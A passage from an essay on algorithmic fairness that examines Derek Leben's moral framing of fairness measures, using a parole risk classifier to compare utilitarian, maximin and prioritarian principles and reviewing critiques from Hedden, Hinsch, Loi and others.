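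Leben's claim is more plausible if it compares weighted with unweighted utility. Under a single threshold, a group with more high-risk members usually has a higher false positive rate, and a weight that raises that group's threshold lowers the rate. But a weight taken from base rates may be too small to matter, or it may overshoot. It can also widen other gaps. In the sample, with a higher threshold for black prisoners, the classifier would catch even fewer of the reoffenders among them.

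Someone who wants parity can instead include it directly in the utility function, as *Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) proposes. Its example is a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, with a budget for driving clients to court. Getting the most court appearances per dollar favours clients who live nearby. With $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese clients tend to live farther away. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues subtract a penalty from total utility, equal to a constant λ times the difference between a group's average spending and the overall average. Policymakers choose λ according to how many missed court dates they would accept for more equal spending. This approach values equality in itself, whereas Leben's utilitarian values it only for its effects.

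### Maximin and priority for the worse off

Leben's other consequentialist principle is maximin, which selects the option whose worst-off party does best. He calls it Prioritarian, but philosophers usually use that word for a less extreme view. In *Equality or Priority?*, Derek Parfit defines the Priority View as the claim that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. On this view, large enough benefits to better-off people can outweigh benefits to the worst off, which maximin never allows.

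Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, gives the idea a mathematical form. A prioritarian puts each person's well-being through a function that always rises but rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, and adds up the results. The three principles can then favour three different options:

| Option | Alice's well-being | Bob's well-being | Sum | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
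| A | 4 | 100 | 104 | 12.0 |
| B | 16 | 81 | 97 | 13.0 |
| C | 17 | 25 | 42 | 9.1 |

A utilitarian chooses A and a prioritarian using square roots chooses B. Maximin requires C, which gives Alice one more unit than B does and Bob 56 fewer. Leben cites an earlier book by Adler for his principle, but Adler defends the square-root kind of function there. Calling maximin prioritarian still has some basis, since Lumer grants in *Prioritarian Welfare Functions* that maximin has prioritarian features, though he denies that it is identical to prioritarianism.

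A bigger problem is that Leben's minimum can pick out a category whose members are not badly off. The printed formula multiplies the weight, utility and rate of each outcome category and takes the smallest product. With the sample's counts, this is the −15,000 for black false negatives, and using rates gives the same category. Its members are the 50 black reoffenders whom the model labelled low risk. Leben's table gives each of them +100 for being free, while the loss falls on the public. Maximising this minimum would mean detaining more black prisoners.

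Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, write the Rawlsian version as the lowest utility of any individual. Using Leben's numbers, if the 400 units of harm from a released reoffender fall on one victim, that victim is worse off than anyone in prison, so the safest way to avoid such an outcome is, alarmingly, to detain everybody.

One could also apply maximin to groups. Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, start from Rawls's concern for the worst-off people and arrive at a model that minimises the highest error rate of any subgroup. The sample classifier misclassifies 8.3% of white prisoners and 30% of black prisoners, so the aim would be to reduce the black group's rate. The new model described above lowers that rate to 25% and would count as an improvement even though it wrongly detains twice as many black prisoners, because an overall error rate does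 not show who bears the errors.

### Comparing utilities, and rules of thumb

Leben acknowledges that comparing people's well-being is notoriously difficult, and says that he merely stipulates his numbers. Card and Smith doubt that anyone can measure welfare well enough for fair comparisons, and conclude that any choice of values is political. In Leben's example, the threshold for detention depends heavily on the values chosen. If the harm from releasing a dangerous prisoner were 200 units instead of 400, the unweighted threshold would rise from 33.3% to 60%. At 800 units, it would fall to 17.6%.

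Another objection is that assigning utilities for every protected group throughout the data is unrealistic. Leben replies on behalf of rule utilitarians, who follow general rules that tend to produce good results instead of calculating each case separately. Researchers could simulate the effects of many models on total utility. He argues that if the highest-ranking models satisfy a certain fairness measure, that would be a strong reason to use that measure as the default.

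This would spare designers much of the calculation, but the simulation itself still needs utilities. The argument would be most convincing if the same measure produced the best results under widely different values. It also matters how models that satisfy the measure perform in general, since a model that detains everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. The work of Corbett-Davies and colleagues makes it unlikely that a parity measure would produce the most immediate utility with equal weights, so the case for one would have to rest on longer-term effects. They give the example of lending preferentially to minorities, which might eventually lead to a more productive distribution of wealth.

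To support the reply, Leben says that researchers have shown how to translate each fairness measure into a utility calculation. He is referring to *Welfare and Distributional Impacts of Fair Classification* by Hu and Chen (2018), who start from a classifier's loan decisions and work out how much a planner would have to value each person's welfare to make the same decisions. Their results are narrower than Leben's claim, because they deal with linear support vector machines, which separate two classes by a flat boundary. Hu and Chen also call their findings preliminary.

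Such a translation does not show that the decisions are good, because someone still has to decide whether the weights are right. If a loan benefits rich people less than poor people, a planner can justify lending to the rich only by giving their welfare extra weight, and Hu and Chen's method assigns that weight. The same translation works for thresholds. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give the example of detaining white defendants above a 10% risk and black defendants above 20%. With Leben's utilities, this amounts to giving black defendants 2.25 times the weight of white defendants.

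Hu and Chen (2019) give a reason to doubt that parity is a good default. They measured a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive a desirable positive label, and studied the effect of tightening a parity constraint. Suppose a lender approves 50% of one group and 30% of another, and a stricter constraint changes this to 40% and 28%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 12, but both groups get fewer loans. Hu and Chen proved that tightening a constraint can leave both groups worse off in this way while also making the classifier less accurate. They found cases of this in the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, with men and women as the groups. Always preferring the "fairer" classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, the principle that a planner should prefer an option that everyone prefers.

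Parfit discusses a similar problem, the Levelling Down Objection, for people who think inequality is bad in itself. They must accept that it would be in one way better if the better off lost their advantages and nobody gained. A consequentialist who values only well-being does not face this problem. But Hu and Chen's measure of welfare is crude, because it counts every approval as a benefit, even a loan the borrower cannot repay. If the stricter constraint mainly removed such loans, both groups might be better off with fewer approvals.

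## Does the conflict between measures force a moral choice?

Leben concludes that designing a model involves difficult moral commitments, and that nobody can say whether it is fair without saying which principle they have in mind. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, no model can satisfy every fairness measure.
2. Each measure expresses a genuine claim of fairness.
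3. Rates of success and error are shares of something that a designer distributes among groups.
4. A principle of just distribution favours some measures over others.
5. Designers therefore have to choose a principle.

Leben illustrates the conclusion with a company that keeps adjusting its model to avoid bad headlines. If it equalises success rates, newspapers report that the algorithm makes more mistakes for group B than for group A. If it equalises error rates, they report that it approves more deserving members of B than of A. If it switches to equality of opportunity, they report that B gets more lucky breaks. The second headline would be accurate only if the company had equalised only false positive rates. Equal false negative rates imply equal true positive rates, so deserving members of both groups would have the same chance of approval.

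Companies may respond by staying vague, waiting for an industry standard or giving up on fairness. Leben advises against all of these, and calls it irresponsible to try to "average across" the choices. He gives no argument for this last point, but one is easy to supply. In the sample classifier, the gaps between groups on his five measures are 0, 0, 43.3, 7.0 and 28.8 percentage points, an average of 15.8. A new model could cut the largest gap, in negative predictive parity, by 20 points while tripling the gap in false positive rates to 21. The average would fall to 14.6, even though the burden of wrongful detention would be much more unequal. Averaging also gives each measure equal weight, which is itself a moral judgement that nobody here has defended.

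This only counts against weights that nobody has justified. Policymakers openly choose the weight of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' penalty for unequal spending on rides to court, and a company could openly choose weights for several fairness measures. So even if all four premises are true, a designer may have to say how much each principle counts rather than pick a single one.

### Whether the measures really conflict

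The proof of the impossibility result is sound, but it concerns exact equality, and Hinsch points out that in practice parity can allow a range of tolerable differences. Suppose a new parole model labels high risk 232 of the 290 white reoffenders and 92 of the 140 black reoffenders, along with 50 of the 310 white non-reoffenders and 11 of the 60 black ones. Saleiro and colleagues' example of a tolerance accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25. The new model passes on four of Leben's five measures:

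| Rate | White prisoners | Black prisoners | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 47.0% | 51.5% | 1.10 |
| Positive predictions correct | 82.3% | 89.3% | 1.09 |
| Negative predictions correct | 81.8% | 50.5% | 0.62 |
| False positive rate | 16.1% | 18.3% | 1.14 |
| True positive rate | 80.0% | 65.7% | 0.82 |

But the result depends on whether the tolerance applies to true positive rates or false negative rates. The model misses 20.0% of white reoffenders and 34.3% of black reoffenders, a ratio of 1.71, so it would fail if the tolerance applied to false negative rates. The measures still conflict even when a generous tolerance lets the model pass.

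Some combinations of measures are compatible even when base rates differ. For example, positive predictive parity and equality of opportunity can both hold if false positive rates are allowed to differ. Someone who thinks only those two measures matter faces no dilemma, so the case for a forced moral choice depends heavily on the premise that every measure expresses a claim of fairness.

### Whether every measure expresses a claim of fairness

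The philosopher Brian Hedden rejected that premise in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). In his main example, people in two rooms hold coins marked with their true chance of landing heads, and a predictor forecasts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. It is hard to see how anyone could predict more fairly. If one room has ten 90% coins and ten 10% coins, and the other has ten 60% coins and ten 40% coins, the base rate is 50% in both rooms, but the expected false positive rate is 10% in the first and 40% in the second. Hedden concludes that gaps like this do not make a predictor unfair. Of the usual measures, he thinks only calibration might be a requirement of fairness.

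Hinsch also keeps one criterion, equal predictive values. He worries that if several measures are equally valid, developers will go "fairness shopping" and choose whichever one suits their economic interests. He argues that unequal error rates may result either from unequal base rates or from a model that works less well for one group, and that we can tell these apart only by comparing predictive values. The coin example is a problem for this argument because the base rates are equal and the predictor uses the best possible evidence about everyone, yet it is unfair by Hinsch's criterion. A forecast of heads is right 90% of the time in the first room and 60% in the second. Hedden and Hinsch propose incompatible ways out of the dilemma.

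Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, reply that examples like Hedden's involve groups with no social importance. Race and religion affect how people interact in many settings, and Loi et al. think an unjustified inequality between such groups is unfair, other things being equal, even if group membership didn't cause it. This seems right about who bears the burden of mistakes. It's less clear that such an inequality makes the predictor unfair, because the predictor would still read every coin correctly if the two rooms held people of different races.

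Loi and colleagues also use an example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Long, to show how much predictive parity permits. A teacher grades papers by 303 Buddhist and 303 Muslim students. In both groups, two thirds of the A grades and two thirds of the B grades are correct. But only 2 of the 102 Buddhists who wrote A papers get an A, compared with 200 of the 201 Muslims who wrote A papers. A Buddhist with an A paper has a strong complaint, and the equal reliability of the teacher's grades for both religions does little to answer it.

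Hinsch also requires reasonable predictive success, so he could say that this teacher is too inaccurate. He treats the justice of unequal error rates as a separate question from procedural fairness, so a designer may have to weigh fairness against justice, which is also a moral choice.

Leben could best reply that discarding a measure requires a moral argument. The theorems do not show which measures matter, and Hedden and Hinsch both rely on judgements about what people owe each other. But if one of them is right, philosophers can settle that question once, and designers won't have to choose between measures for each model.

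### Whether rates are something to distribute

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, separate prediction from allocation. An employment agency might predict which jobseekers will still be out of work in six months, but it also needs a rule for who gets a place on a support programme. Theories of justice apply to that rule. A rule based on need would help jobseekers whose resources are below some threshold. One that gives priority to the worse off would rank people by hardship, and one based on desert might reward past contributions to public welfare. None of these rules distributes rates of success or error. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that measures implementing equality of opportunity make sense only when people should get what they deserve.

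If they are right, Leben should first have decided what should happen to a prisoner with a given risk, as someone applying a theory of justice to parole would. Instead, he assumes that the high-risk label means prison, and then considers how to distribute the mistakes.

Another difficulty, as Loi and colleagues point out, is that equal group rates are compatible with very different chances for individuals. A false positive rate of 10% could mean that every non-reoffender runs a 10% risk of being wrongly labelled, or that one in ten, perhaps those from a certain neighbourhood, are certain to be. The second is closer to how most algorithms work, because they always give the same output for the same input.

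In 2024 Corinna Hertweck, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi argued in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* that fairness measures do not represent ideals of distributive justice. An ideal concerns who should get what, whereas fairness measures concern how departures from it affect different groups. Suppose justice requires releasing exactly those prisoners who will not reoffend. A lottery would treat many prisoners unjustly but spread the injustice evenly between races, while a good model would make far fewer mistakes but might spread them unevenly.

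One can repair Leben's premise by saying that designers distribute the chance of a wrongful burden, which people do have a stake in. But then his theories of justice need an extra step. Someone who believes that people should get what they deserve has a view about the ideal outcome, but not necessarily about how to distribute failures to achieve it.

In *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, the philosopher Will Fleisher treats the measures as evidence of unfairness rather than definitions of it. Pieces of evidence can conflict without paradox. On this view, the gap in the sample's false positive rates would be a reason to investigate, and the cause might turn out to be unequal base rates or poor data about black prisoners. This is a sensible way to audit a model, but it is less helpful to an engineer who wants to train one under a fairness constraint, because the engineer has to specify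 what to equalise.

### Whether a principle selects a measure

Loi and colleagues show that a single principle can lead to different measures. Their principle, fair equality of chances, is that people with an equal claim to a benefit should have the same expectation of receiving it, whatever their socially salient group. If U is the benefit or harm, J is whatever justifies unequal outcomes, and g and g′ are any two groups, then for every value j of J,

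**E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j).**

J, the justifier, could be need, effort or anything else that a theory of justice treats as relevant. If the benefit is the decision and the justifier is a person's true class, the formula becomes equalized odds. If the benefit is the true outcome and the justifier is the decision, it becomes predictive parity.

One example of equalized odds is a city that gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school early. The money is the benefit, and children are justified in receiving it if they would otherwise leave. Among children who would leave, the chance of getting the money should therefore be the same for every race. The same should hold among children who would stay.

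For predictive parity, Loi and colleagues imagine a company that lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and recommends racing only to people who are unlikely to have a fatal crash. The benefit is survival, and on the moral theory they assume, drivers who were warned have a weaker claim to it than drivers who were encouraged to race. Drivers who get the same recommendation should then have the same chance of surviving, whatever their group. They admit that they chose an unusual theory to make this example work, and that it ignores the enjoyment of racing.

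Parole looks more like the cash example. If release is the benefit and not being a future reoffender justifies it, the principle requires equalized odds, and the sample classifier fails. But this changes if the benefit depends on a person's group as well as on the decision. Suppose Leben's weight of 1.4 is part of what black non-reoffenders gain from release and lose from detention. White non-reoffenders then average 71.0 units and black non-reoffenders 70.0, so the classifier very nearly satisfies the principle for non-reoffenders. This is strange because Leben introduced the weight to make the wrongful detention of black prisoners count for more. It happens because the weight also makes release more valuable, so a group with fewer releases can have the same average.

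Rival principles can also lead to the same measure, as compensation and desert do for parole if release is the favourable outcome. A designer who names a principle must therefore also say what the benefit is and what justifies an unequal share of it. People who agree on the principle may disagree about both.

### Changing the decision instead

Some critics would rather change the decision, or the institution that makes it, than choose between measures. Ben Green argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the dilemma arises from looking at one decision in isolation. Reformers could instead reduce the social inequalities behind unequal base rates, or reduce the harm that follows from a bad prediction. In the parole example, suppose that a non-reoffender given a high-risk label got supervised release and lost 20 units instead of 200. The false positive rates would stay the same,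 but the ten black prisoners wrongly labeled high-risk would lose 200 units in total instead of 2,000. The reform might make the public less safe, which is a different trade-off from the one between measures.

In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton criticize researchers for picking one feature of an ideal world, such as equal error rates, and treating any departure from it as the problem to fix. This approach ignores how the gap arose, who is responsible for it and whether closing it would help. Loi and colleagues accept part of this criticism, granting that the conditions under which their principle supports a familiar measure may rarely hold in practice, for instance because the recorded outcomes are biased.

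None of this helps a parole board that has to decide cases now, because it will use some rule, and any rule has error rates. But the critics show that Leben considers too few options. The company in his example repeatedly adjusts its model but never considers whether to use a model at all or what should follow from its predictions. Those are also moral choices, and they may affect people more than the choice of measure.

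### Leben's later answer

Leben does not endorse a principle in the 2020 paper, but in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023) he adopts liberal egalitarianism, which he associates with John Rawls, Ronald Dworkin, G. A. Cohen and John Roemer. On the version he favours, it is fair to treat people differently only because of features that were plausibly under their control. A lender may consider an applicant's late payments but not their parents' education, even if the parents' education predicts repayment.

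He describes this as fairness to individuals, not as parity between groups or a remedy for past injustice. The two can conflict. He cites figures for 2019 that put the median wealth of Black families in the United States at about $24,000 and that of White families at $188,000, and argues that forcing equal lending rates would inevitably be unfair to some individuals. Leben lists three ways to deal with such conflicts:

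- Decide that one kind of fairness matters more, and explain why.
- Use only group measures that take qualifications into account, such as equalized odds or equality of opportunity.
- Give people evidence that a model did not discriminate against historically disadvantaged groups, but refuse to do so for privileged groups.

Leben doesn't choose between the measures. Equalized odds looks closest to his theory but doesn't fit it exactly, because it compares people with the same true class, whether or not they had any control over that class. A lender could satisfy equalized odds while using parents' education, which his theory forbids. The theory mainly restricts the reasons for a decision, and he tests it with counterfactuals, such as whether an applicant would have received the loan if their race had been different. Such questions can't be answered from the counts in the 2020 paper's sample.

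Leben's book *AI Fairness* (MIT Press, 2025) sets out what the publisher calls a theory of algorithmic justice, inspired by Rawls. It keeps the main claim of the 2020 paper, that companies will have to choose which measure they think is correct, and adds recommendations for companies and regulators. The book's core principles include autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact, according to Miller's Carnegie Mellon University article, *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*. Under these principles, AI systems should be at least minimally accurate, avoid irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity.

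Miller's summary does not match these principles to measures, and "equal impact" could correspond to more than one. The sample classifier passes if "equal impact" means that the same share of each group should go to prison, but fails if it means that prisoners who would not reoffend should have the same chance of release.

Leben drew on Rawls in 2017, in *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. The 2020 paper includes maximin, but only as a rule for ranking outcomes. It does not cite Rawls or include a contract between free and equal people among its principles. Rawls imagined an original position, in which people choose the principles for their society's main institutions without knowing their own place in it. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI increasingly shapes those institutions, so Rawlsian standards such as public justification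 apply to it too.

In *Rawls's Original Position and Algorithmic Fairness*, Ulrik Franke identifies four difficulties with using the original position to choose an algorithm. One is that attitudes to risk may differ, since Rawls's parties are choosing the terms of their whole lives and so have more reason to be cautious than people choosing a rule for one kind of loan. Another is deciding who the parties are, since a parole model affects victims and prisoners' families as well as prisoners. It is also unclear whether the least advantaged are the people the algorithm treats worst or those already worst off in society. Finally, Rawls's parties don't know how likely they are to end up in any position, but a sensible choice of algorithm often requires probabilities. Franke thinks the thought experiment can still be useful if one takes these difficulties into account.

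The measure the parties prefer can also depend on what they know. Someone who knows only that they will be one of the prisoners in Leben's sample has the same chance of being wrongly labelled high-risk in either group. If they also know that they will not reoffend, they have a reason to want equal false positive rates.
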